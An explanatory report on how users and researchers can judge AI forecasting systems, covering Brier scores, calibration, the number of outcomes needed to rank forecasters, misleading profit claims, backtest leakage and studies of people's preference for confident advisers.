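# Can Everyday Users Tell Whether AI Forecasts Are Any Good?

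## What makes a probability forecast good, and what AI forecasters can now do

A probability forecast states the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 7% chance that a company goes bankrupt this year. Meteorologists were experimenting with such forecasts in the first half of the twentieth century. Election modellers, forecasting websites and prediction markets (where people bet on events) now produce them on most subjects of public interest. Anyone can also ask an AI system a question about the future and get a forecast with a rationale, which is a written explanation of the forecast. It matters whether users can tell good forecasts from bad ones, because they will act on some of these forecasts and because AI companies train their models partly on what users like.

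In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking a system built by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system took five minutes, charged $8, and answered 7%, citing 212 sources and giving four reasons. These included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that few people will keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. Alexander then put the question to a rival system, Preseen, which answered 8.8%, and to a skilled human forecaster, who gave 5–10% depending on how the question was interpreted. Most users will do less checking than this, and even Alexander can't make the decisive check, against the actual outcome, until 2040.

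Many questions resolve sooner, but a user who asked in March about an event in June has little reason to come back and compare the forecast with the outcome. A typical user has only the probability and the accompanying text, since chat windows don't normally show how the system's past forecasts turned out. Some public pages offer more. For example, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts from three AI companies beside those of experts and the public, and lets readers filter the questions by whether the outcome is known.

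### Scoring a probability

A single 70% forecast is hard to call right or wrong. If the event fails to happen, the forecaster had allowed a 30% chance of exactly that. The usual remedy is to score many forecasts and average. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score that most forecasting research still uses. Take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. (Brier counted the gap for "rain" and the gap for "no rain" separately and added them, so his scores run from 0 to 2. The version now common for yes/no questions runs from 0 to 1.)

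Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. Forecaster A says 70%, forecaster B says 90%, a third says 50%, and a fourth claims certainty. The table gives their scores in each case.

| Forecast | Score if it happens (7 times in 10) | Score if it does not (3 times in 10) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% (A) | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = **0.21** |
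| 90% (B) | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = **0.25** |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the average score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term, here 0.21, comes from the randomness of the event, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is the penalty for the gap between the forecast and the true chance. B is overconfident by 20 percentage points and so gets a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04, the same as the person who said 50%.

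B still gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten, with 0.01 against A's 0.09. Someone who sees only one outcome will therefore usually conclude that B is the better forecaster, and would need to see many more to correct that impression.

A could not improve on 0.21 by giving any forecast other than 70%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe, and as strictly proper if they expect a worse score from stating anything else. The Brier score is strictly proper. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the score is the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, A averages 0.42, B averages 0.34, and the person who claims certainty gets the best average, 0.30.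 A forecaster rewarded by that rule would learn to exaggerate. Brier had such gaming in mind when he wrote that, under his score, a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Being proper also makes a score a candidate for the reward when developers train a model on how events turned out.

### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

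An average score combines two abilities that a user might care about separately, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

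If it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. But the forecasts are useless to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella today. The forecaster is only repeating the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen, and has no discrimination. Gneiting and Raftery note that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, which is how close forecasts are to 0% or 100%.

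A second forecaster says 90% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. On the other 80 days this forecaster says 15%, and it rains on 12. The calibration is again perfect, but the score falls to 0.12 because these forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. A third forecaster picks out the same 20 days but says 60% for them and 40% for the rest. This forecaster is badly calibrated and scores about 0.19, which still beats the first forecaster, whose calibration was perfect. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) notes that a forecaster with better calibration can have a worse Brier score, and that calibration can matter more than the score to someone who is managing risk and needs events given a 5% chance to happen 5% of the time.

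The base-rate forecaster is a problem for users because its answers look reasonable. They are moderate and easy to justify (it usually rains three days in ten), and no outcome makes them look very wrong. Skilled forecasters sensibly start from the base rate too, but they add value by knowing when to move away from it.

Most people would instead judge a forecaster by whether it picked the winner. Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary forecasters predicting an event with a true probability of 60%. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. Both pick the same side, so both are right 60% of the time, but Alice's expected Brier score is better, at 0.24 against Bob's 0.40.

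Counting correct calls also makes forecasters of rare events look more skilled than they are. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a World Meteorological Organization reference guide, gives a made-up year of rain forecasts that were correct on 83% of days. But it rained on only 105 of 365 days, so someone who said "no rain" every morning would have been correct on 71%.

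Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the company compared their forecasts for 16 US Senate races with prices on the betting site Polymarket. The superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume that the Democrat would win Alaska, which was still uncalled, but the superforecasters also led if she lost. The two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. A count of correct picks would credit only the superforecasters there, although both forecasts were close to even. Iowa accounts for only about 0.006 of the 0.015 gap in scores. The rest came from how confident each side was in candidates they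 both favoured, which a count of correct picks doesn't measure. Sixteen races on one night, scored by a company with an interest in the result, are weak evidence about who forecasts better in general.

A Brier score on its own doesn't help a user much, because it depends on how hard the questions were. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported 0.101 for GPT-4.5 on their set of questions. Yang and colleagues reported 0.184 for the newer GPT-5 on theirs, which were mostly sports bets and on which even the betting market scored 0.187. These results don't show that the older model forecasts better, because scores can be compared fairly only when the forecasters answered the same questions.

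### AI forecasting assistants

An AI forecasting assistant is an AI system that users can ask how likely a future event is and why. The simplest is a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Specialised systems mostly run the same models inside a scaffold, a program that takes the model through a longer process of research and estimation.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a plain version as a baseline in its tournaments for AI forecasters, or bots. Metaculus describes how it works. A search service gathers recent news, and a prompt of about thirty lines then asks the model to write down four things:

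- how much time is left
- what happens if nothing changes
- one way the answer could turn out to be No
- one way it could turn out to be Yes

The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model then gives a probability. The bot does this five times and combines the probabilities.

More elaborate systems add steps. Cassi AI's system breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries for each, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots combine several forecasts, adjust the result to correct its calibration, and limit how close it can get to 0% or 100%. The number a user sees may therefore be a statistically corrected median of several runs, in which case the rationale beside it doesn't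 fully explain how the number was produced.

### How good they were in late 2026

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on tournament questions. Some of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that AI had likely matched superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Cassi's system led, and both it and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Half of the benchmark consists of "dataset" questions, which a program generates from economic statistics, share prices and similar series. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on those in May. The other half comes from prediction markets and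 forecasting sites, and often calls for judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the median of the superforecasters' forecasts on those questions.

Parity here means that the test failed to find a difference (p = 0.41 for Cassi), which is weaker than showing that none exists. The institute also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises further objections to the market questions. Some of them, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, can be answered by looking up data in a climate database. An earlier model's forecasts also had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices, so a high score might partly reflect copying. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the copying objection is serious for users in particular, because a system that relies on market prices has none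 to use when someone asks about a matter that no market covers.

To avoid relying on old human forecasts, Metaculus hires ten professional forecasters each season to answer the same questions as the bots. Neither side can see the other's forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on separate questions and takes the median of their forecasts (or an average, for numerical questions). Its head-to-head score for a question that resolves Yes is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability), so zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals did better.

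*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead of the bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A gap of 0.26 points is the difference between giving 70% and giving 69.8% to something that then happens. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, which is like 70% against 57%. Individual humans keep a small edge, since four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot.

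Those are specialised systems, but most people use a general chatbot. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasters and expects them to match top humans by the end of 2026. The six-month gap is one well-connected observer's estimate, but it roughly fits two other results. Metaculus found that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model, and the best plain baseline bot in the spring tournament came 18th out of 173.

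### From average skill to a particular answer

Simply believing an AI forecast, without trying to judge it, is decent advice for someone who uses a system with a strong public record on the kind of question it was tested on. The advice doesn't extend far beyond that case, even if the systems are as good as superforecasters.

AI forecasting products vary widely in accuracy. When Metaculus pooled all 274 summer bots instead of the best ten, the team scored 12 points below the professionals, which is like giving 62% where they gave 70%. Combining forecasts usually helps, so a bot picked at random probably does even worse. Weak systems can also write fluent rationales, so users may not be able to tell from a reply whether a strong or weak system produced it.

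Users also ask conditional questions that tournaments leave out, such as what will happen if they take a job or if a law passes. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Specialists told Alexander that they expect this ability to improve gradually as the systems get smarter. They thought it was still worse than top superforecasters' ability, and would not guess how it compares with an average smart person's. Forecasts about AI itself have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did solve one. A single miss like this proves little, but most of the misses about AI have been in the same direction.

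In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a skilled forecaster who works with Preseen, says he thinks AI systems are now close to top human forecasters. He also reports that they are sometimes overconfident in their own reasoning, miss connections, or fail to load a web page that a person could read. A system with an excellent average can still make any of these mistakes in the answer a user gets, and its rationale will not normally mention that a page failed to load.

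Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good. It can match what the forecaster really thinks, match what happens, or help somebody make a better decision. A user reading a rationale can form some view on whether the number fits the reasoning and whether the answer is useful to them. But they cannot see how well the forecast matches what happens, which the Brier score measures.

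Alexander ran into this himself when he asked the same two systems about a US–China treaty to slow down AI. His own movement had put money and energy into that cause, and the systems put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was probably outside what such systems are good at, and carried on. He may be right, but he admitted it was a bad look to reject the forecasters the first time they challenged his worldview.

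## The statistics: how many outcomes it takes to tell a good forecaster from a bad one

The single outcome of whether the US and China sign a treaty will barely help Alexander decide whether 1% or 2.2% was the better forecast. Even a judge who recorded every forecast, waited for every result and scored them all correctly could rank two forecasters the wrong way round, because luck has a large effect on short records. How often this happens depends on how much the forecasters differ in skill and how many separate outcomes the judge has seen.

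### From one event to fifty-seven

Forecasters A and B from the earlier example say 70% and 90% about events with a true chance of 70%. B's Brier score is better than A's by 0.08 each time an event happens and worse by 0.32 each time one doesn't, so one event that doesn't happen offsets four that do. Over any run of events, A is ahead if more than one in five don't happen, and B is ahead if the share is smaller.

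After a single event, B has the better score 70% of the time. Over ten independent events, where the result of one has no bearing on the others, B leads only if at most one fails to happen. The probability of that is 0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 15%. Exactly two failures produce a tie, with a probability of 45 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸, or about 23%. A leads in the remaining 62% of cases. So after ten outcomes, which is more than most users will ever collect on one subject, the worse forecaster still has about a 38% chance of being level or ahead.

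To find how many events A needs for a reliable lead, start with the average gain per event, which is 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04. (This is the penalty B pays for being 20 points too high.) The standard deviation of the gain, a measure of how much it varies from event to event, is about 0.183. Over *n* events the expected lead grows in proportion to *n*, while the random variation around it grows only with √*n*. Under the normal approximation, A is ahead with 95% probability once the expected lead is 1.645 times its standard deviation:

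0.04 × *n* = 1.645 × 0.183 × √*n*, which gives *n* ≈ 57.

If one forecaster states the true chance *q* and the other is always off by *d*, the same steps show that the judge needs about 10.8 × *q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *d*² events, so halving the error quadruples the number. The judge would need about 230 events if B said 80% instead of 90%, and about 900 if B said 75%.

### Presidential elections and the problem of linked results

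Some subjects will never produce that many outcomes. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long a skilled election forecaster would need to build a better record than a pundit who flips a coin. They made three generous assumptions: the forecaster's skill never changes, the pundit has none of the forecaster's information, and each election is independent of the last.

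| Share of elections the forecaster calls correctly | Elections needed to lead the coin-flipper with 95% probability | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had called three of the previous four elections correctly, which would put it in the 75% row.

Comparing two good forecasters takes far longer. In a second calculation, the true chance of a victory is 89% in every election, and one forecaster gives 89% while a rival gives 85%. The first needs 647 elections, or 2,588 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. The rule of thumb above gives about 660 elections, so the number is large because the two forecasts are close, not because of anything unusual about politics.

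An obvious response is to count states, since each election produces about fifty state results as well as a national one. But state results are linked. If the polls overstate one party in Ohio, they probably overstate it in Michigan too, and a forecaster who relied on them will be wrong in both. Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in a forecaster's measured accuracy after *T* elections with *N* states each:

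Variance = σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ (*N* × *T*) + σ²ρ ÷ *T*

σ² is the variance of a single call, and ρ is the correlation between the forecaster's errors in any two states in the same year. Adding states shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. If ρ is 0.2, fifty states provide about as much information as 4.6 independent ones, and adding every county would not raise that number above five.

They simulated thousands of years of elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model and treated that model as the truth. It took 14 elections for state-level Brier scores to reliably distinguish a forecaster who knew the true probabilities from one who just repeated FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast. It took 21 to distinguish the same forecaster from one who used *The Economist*'s forecast.

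AI benchmarks have many more questions, but some of those are linked too. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested their method on 1,587 ForecastBench questions, some of which asked the same thing about the same data series at different dates. A forecaster who misjudges the direction of a share price in June will probably misjudge it in July as well. The number of questions in an advertised test is therefore an upper limit on the amount of independent evidence, which may be much smaller.

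The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has worked on *The Economist*'s forecasts, thinks Grimmer and colleagues overstate their case. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* he argues that their comparison with a coin-flipper counts only who won, while forecasters also predict the margin of victory, which carries more information. Reagan's landslide in 1984 would have been enough to discredit a forecaster who had called that election a toss-up, without waiting for 24 elections.

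Gelman is right about coin flips, but he agrees that we can't use results to rank the serious forecasts. The recent record supports him. In 2008 and 2012, forecasts based on polls came closer to the final vote share than forecasts based on the economy and incumbency. In 2016 and 2020 the order was reversed, so anyone who chose the more accurate method after 2012 would have had the less accurate one for the next two elections. Over all four elections, the two methods' average errors were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points.

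Margins also help only when the answer to a question depends on a number. A user who asks an AI forecasting assistant whether a company will be sold, or whether a visa will arrive by August, will usually learn only whether it happened.

### Judging forecasters by other questions, or by their methods

AI systems are easier to test than election forecasters because they can answer hundreds of questions a month. A user who cannot test a system on the question at hand could rely on its record on other questions. Grimmer and colleagues doubted this approach for elections. Each kind of contest has its own difficulties, so a forecaster's record in sports or congressional races is evidence about presidential races only under strong assumptions.

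*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scores each source of forecasts by the profit an imaginary trader would make by betting on its forecasts. A trader who believed Polymarket's prices and placed bets on Kalshi, a rival prediction market, made 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contest and 49 cents in the battleground states. The same trader lost money on the races for governor, where a trader who believed Kalshi's prices and bet against Polymarket's made 23 cents per dollar. Only one statistical model clearly beat Kalshi, and it did so in House districts, where the contracts were six days old and very little money had changed hands.

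So a user who picked a source for its record on presidential elections would have picked the wrong one for governors' races, although both are American elections. This evidence is thin, because contests of the same type tend to move together and luck could account for either result. But there is also little evidence that skill does carry over from one kind of question to another. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that doing well on forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general, and they point out that benchmark questions over-represent the topics competitive forecasters enjoy. A long record on similar questions is still a user's best guide, but it becomes less reliable as the user's question gets less like the ones in the record.

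A forecaster's methods can be judged before any outcome is known. Some models gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016, and Gelman argues that such forecasts can come from underestimating polling errors unrelated to sample size, which statisticians had studied for decades. Grimmer and colleagues accept that criteria like openness and sound statistics rule out psychics and "prescient barn animals". But these criteria mostly remove the worst forecasters. Those who remain disagree about questions that also divide experts, and only outcomes could settle those questions.

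### Why dramatic successes mislead

People rarely judge forecasters on a full set of outcomes. They focus on crashes, storms and upsets, and on whoever predicted them. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that judging forecasters this way can rank a terrible forecaster above a perfect one.

Lerch and colleagues simulated a quantity that is partly predictable and partly random. The perfect forecaster forecasts exactly the predictable part. The "extremist" adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast every time, a huge exaggeration for a quantity that usually lies between −2 and 2. Over 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against the perfect forecaster's 1.35. Very high outcomes occur mostly when the random part is large.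 Nobody can foresee that, so the perfect forecast tends to be too low in these cases, and adding 2.5 brings it closer on average.

If the public checks forecasters' work only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a sensible strategy, because forecasters can be punished severely for failing to warn of one. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

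The remedy is to sort cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. A user can take every time the forecaster predicted a crash and count how often a crash followed.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains the reasoning. Extreme events are rare, so people who consider all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a single piece of evidence predict them often and are occasionally right.

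Suppose that 90 careful forecasters each make a bold prediction once in a hundred rounds and are right half the time, while ten reckless forecasters each make one every round and are right one time in ten. In an average round, the careful group makes 0.45 correct bold predictions and the reckless group makes 1. The reckless group is only a tenth of the forecasters but makes more than two-thirds of the correct bold predictions.

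Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on forecasts that economists gave to *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the economists who had a big success against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long run. One of them, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after a clothing manufacturer told him it couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods.

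The result depends on the mix of forecasters. If everyone who made bold predictions had good private information, a success would count in their favour. But a user who hears only about the success can't tell whether the forecaster had such information. The same problem arises when an AI company advertises the one upset its system predicted.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

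A forecaster can pass a calibration test without being useful, even though the test uses all the forecasts. The base-rate forecaster, who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, passes by knowing only how often it rains. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can pass in the long run without knowing even that, whatever the weather turns out to be.

They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent that chooses the weather. If Nature could work out each forecast in advance, it could make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain was below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise, and the forecasts would be very poorly calibrated. The forecaster prevents this by choosing forecasts partly at random.

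In one simple version, the forecaster tracks how often it has rained after each number on the scale, such as 30% or 40%. If no number has a perfect record, then for some pair of neighbouring numbers, it must have rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. The forecaster picks between those two at random, with odds that make the expected errors cancel. Over time, the observed frequencies approach the stated chances. A program could do this using only a record of past rain.

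Running more calibration tests doesn't solve the problem. Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable* extends the result by showing that an ignorant forecaster who knows the list of tests beforehand can pass all of them, even if the list is endless.

Foster and Hart (2026) explain in *Proper Calibeating* that expertise shows up in the refinement part of the Brier score, which measures how well the forecasts sort events into likely and unlikely ones. The Brier score is the sum of this part and a calibration part, and lower is better for both.

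The forecaster who picked out the 20 wettest days but said 60% for them and 40% for the rest scores 0.19, of which about 0.07 is for calibration and 0.12 for refinement. Someone with the records could fix the calibration by replacing each 60% with 90% and each 40% with 15%, the actual frequencies of rain. The base-rate forecaster scores 0 for calibration and 0.21 for refinement, and replacing the percentages wouldn't help because every day has the same forecast. An AI company that advertises only good calibration is therefore reporting the part of the score that is easiest to get right.

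### What an advertised track record can hide

In 2026 some companies began to advertise trading profits instead of scores. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said their system was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander acknowledged that this could be luck, but believed them both.

Profits are harder to fake than calibration because someone else has to lose the money. But a trader's profits are hard to interpret without knowing how many others tried, and traders who lose money don't advertise it. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2026) examined 1,541,104 Polymarket accounts and found that about 69% had lost money, while the top 1% had collected 89% of all the gains.

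Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying it by about 57,000. Winning sixteen double-or-nothing bets in a row would do it, and at fair odds the chance of that is 1 in 65,536. If all 1.5 million Polymarket accounts tried this, about 23 would succeed by luck alone. Hardly anyone bets that way, so the number of lucky fortunes this size must be far smaller. The founder's total could also have come from thousands of small profitable bets, which would be strong evidence of skill. To judge the claim, a reader would need to know the number and sizes of the bets and the results of any other accounts the company ran.

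Win rates have similar problems. Jia and Sun's first filter for "smart money" includes a win rate of at least 65% over at least 20 events. Someone guessing 20 fair coin tosses has a 13% chance of getting at least 13 right, so Jia and Sun treat the filter as a starting point and add a statistical test. The test must account for linked events. In their simulations, 12.5% to 39.4% of the accounts labelled skilled were false positives when the test ignored the links, compared with 0.4% to 0.6% when it accounted for them.

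Some traders in these markets are skilled, however. The Jerusalem Post describes a working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues that covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025. About 3% of traders were skilled, meaning that they consistently moved prices towards the right answer. *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket*, published by ForkLog, reports that only about 12% of the top earners belonged to this group, and that around 60% of the lucky winners later lost money. LeCompte (2026), in *Wisdom of a Few?*, adds that 44% of the skilled traders were still skilled when the researchers checked them on new data. That is far above 3%, so a carefully analysed record is much more informative than a list of the biggest winners.

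A company that runs many bots can advertise the one with the best record, even if that bot was just lucky. The way to avoid this is to choose the bots using one set of questions and score them on another, as Metaculus does with its team of ten bots.

Leaderboards also give developers a reason to gamble. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark in which many questions depend on who wins an evenly matched presidential election. A bot that picks one candidate and answers all those questions as if that candidate will win has a half chance of scoring very well and a half chance of scoring very badly. It is much more likely to come first than a bot that reports its real probabilities, even though the second bot has the better expected score. If two bots pick opposite candidates, one of them is sure to score very well.

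Even without hiding any results, an advertiser could make a record look better by choosing how to average it. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines purchases of longshots, which are cheap bets on unlikely outcomes. These purchases show a loss if every market counts equally or if all the money is pooled, but a profit if related contracts are grouped into events and each event counts equally.

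### Tests on events the model may remember

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often use backtests, in which they ask a model about past events as though it did not yet know the results. But the choice of questions can give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so if a 2025 test includes only resolved questions, the presence of this one reveals that the answer is no. In one published dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this reason.

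Developers also write questions from old news reports, which favours events that happened. One such question, which few people would think to ask in advance, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024.

A second danger is that language models learn from text up to a cutoff date, and that text may include the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a vague memory of the outcome improves a model's score a lot. Suppose a model with no such memory would have given 40% to something that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

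The usual check for leakage is whether a model scores better on events before its cutoff than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie found that this check doesn't work. They tested five leading models using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so memory could not have helped. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because a model's general knowledge is freshest near its cutoff. A fair test needs an outside reference, such as a similar model that cannot have seen the outcomes. Using such references, they examined five models that had looked suspicious and found no significant leakage around the dates they tested.

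Results on economic data are less reassuring. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models a set of economic statistics and told them to ignore any information from after a certain date. They then changed only the supposed date of the forecast, from the real one to one far in the future. A model that followed the instruction should have given the same range of forecasts both times, but none did. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that modern models could recall which years had strong growth from the date alone.

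These findings are compatible. In Zhang and Stadie's analysis, memory helps most with outcomes that surprised people and that the training text covered well. Famous booms and recessions meet both conditions. A backtest on such events deserves little trust unless the developer can show that the model did not remember them. Forecasts recorded before the outcome, as in ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments, avoid the problem.

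### What a user can check today

Users can test forecasts without waiting for outcomes by asking for several related ones and checking whether they are consistent. Yuan and colleagues use the example of a candidate who has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Anyone who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. AI systems often make such mistakes because they answer each question separately. When Yuan and colleagues asked a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 for the chance of an event and the chance of its opposite, the sum typically missed 100% by about 22 percentage points (root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses).

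Inconsistency is useful evidence, and earlier research found that more consistent AI forecasters also tend to be more accurate. But the check shows only that something is wrong, not which number to change. Averaging the two forecasts in the election example would make both 45%. If the true chances were 50% and 40%, both forecasts would improve. If they were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct, and averaging would make it wrong.

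Yuan and colleagues also trained a model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts and adjust the numbers together. This cut each type of inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. They also tried a simpler approach, asking a language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts. This removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse.

A forecaster can give perfectly consistent answers that are all wrong, as long as the errors offset each other. If a user asks A and B for the chance that the event will *not* happen, A will say 30% and B will say 10%. Each forecaster's two answers add up to 100%, but B is still overconfident by 20 points.

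## Laboratory experiments: do people prefer confident advisers to accurate ones

Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 70% chance and forecaster B gives it 90%, and the user has no past outcomes to judge them by. Psychologists have studied choices like this since the 1990s. They usually invent the advisers, decide how confident and how accurate each will be, and ask people which one they would rather follow. This separates confidence from accuracy, which often go together outside the laboratory because an adviser who sounds sure sometimes has good reason to be.

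Yates, Price and colleagues (1996), in *Good probabilistic forecasters*, looked at forecasting from the consumer's side. They proposed that people prefer forecasters who make extreme judgments, meaning probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Under the Brier score, however, a forecaster who says 90% instead of 70% gets a better expected score only if the true chance is above 80%. If consumers prefer the 90% forecast whatever the true chance is, they will often favour the forecaster with the worse expected score.

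### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments with college students. Each student evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. An early account of the work by Wake Forest University (2001) reports that the advisers judged 24 stocks and that two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

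Such a preference can lead people to choose the adviser whose probabilities are less accurate. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the moderate adviser says either 70% or 30% for each of the 24 stocks, the extreme adviser says 90% or 10%, and they always lean the same way. If both lean the right way on 17 stocks, the moderate adviser's Brier score is 0.21 and the extreme adviser's is worse, at 0.24.

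The second and third experiments examined the reason. An adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was. In the third experiment, it also affected how many correct calls they thought the adviser had made. Both beliefs were related to which adviser they preferred. Under what Price and Stone called the confidence heuristic, people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. The second assumption is a particular problem because people who misjudge an adviser's record can't use it to correct their first impression.

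Trusting confident advisers can make sense. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that in earlier studies, where advisers chose how confident to be, confident advisers were often more accurate. In some of those studies, advisers also earned more when the person they advised got the answer right, which gave them a reason to report their confidence honestly. Many professional advisers instead earn money when people buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate.

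Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. The advisers were overconfident, which helped them make sales, and they were more overconfident when they competed for customers than when each had a customer to themselves. So customers who rely on confidence give advisers a reason to exaggerate it, which makes confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

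### The appeal of a definite forecast

Keren and Teigen argued in 2001 that people look for definitive predictions. Nakamura's *How surprising is “1% for winning 1000yen”* reports that they found people preferred extreme probabilities, such as 10% or 90%, to 50%, and preferred 90% to 10%.

Nakamura makes a reasonable case for the first preference using information theory, which measures how much a message reduces uncertainty. Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening has one bit of uncertainty about it. A trustworthy forecast of 90% or 10% reduces that to about 0.47 bits, while a forecast of 50% doesn't reduce it. Nakamura adds that the value of a forecast should depend on what the listener already believes. Someone who was already 90% sure learns nothing from a forecast of 90%, but would learn a good deal from a trustworthy forecast of 50%.

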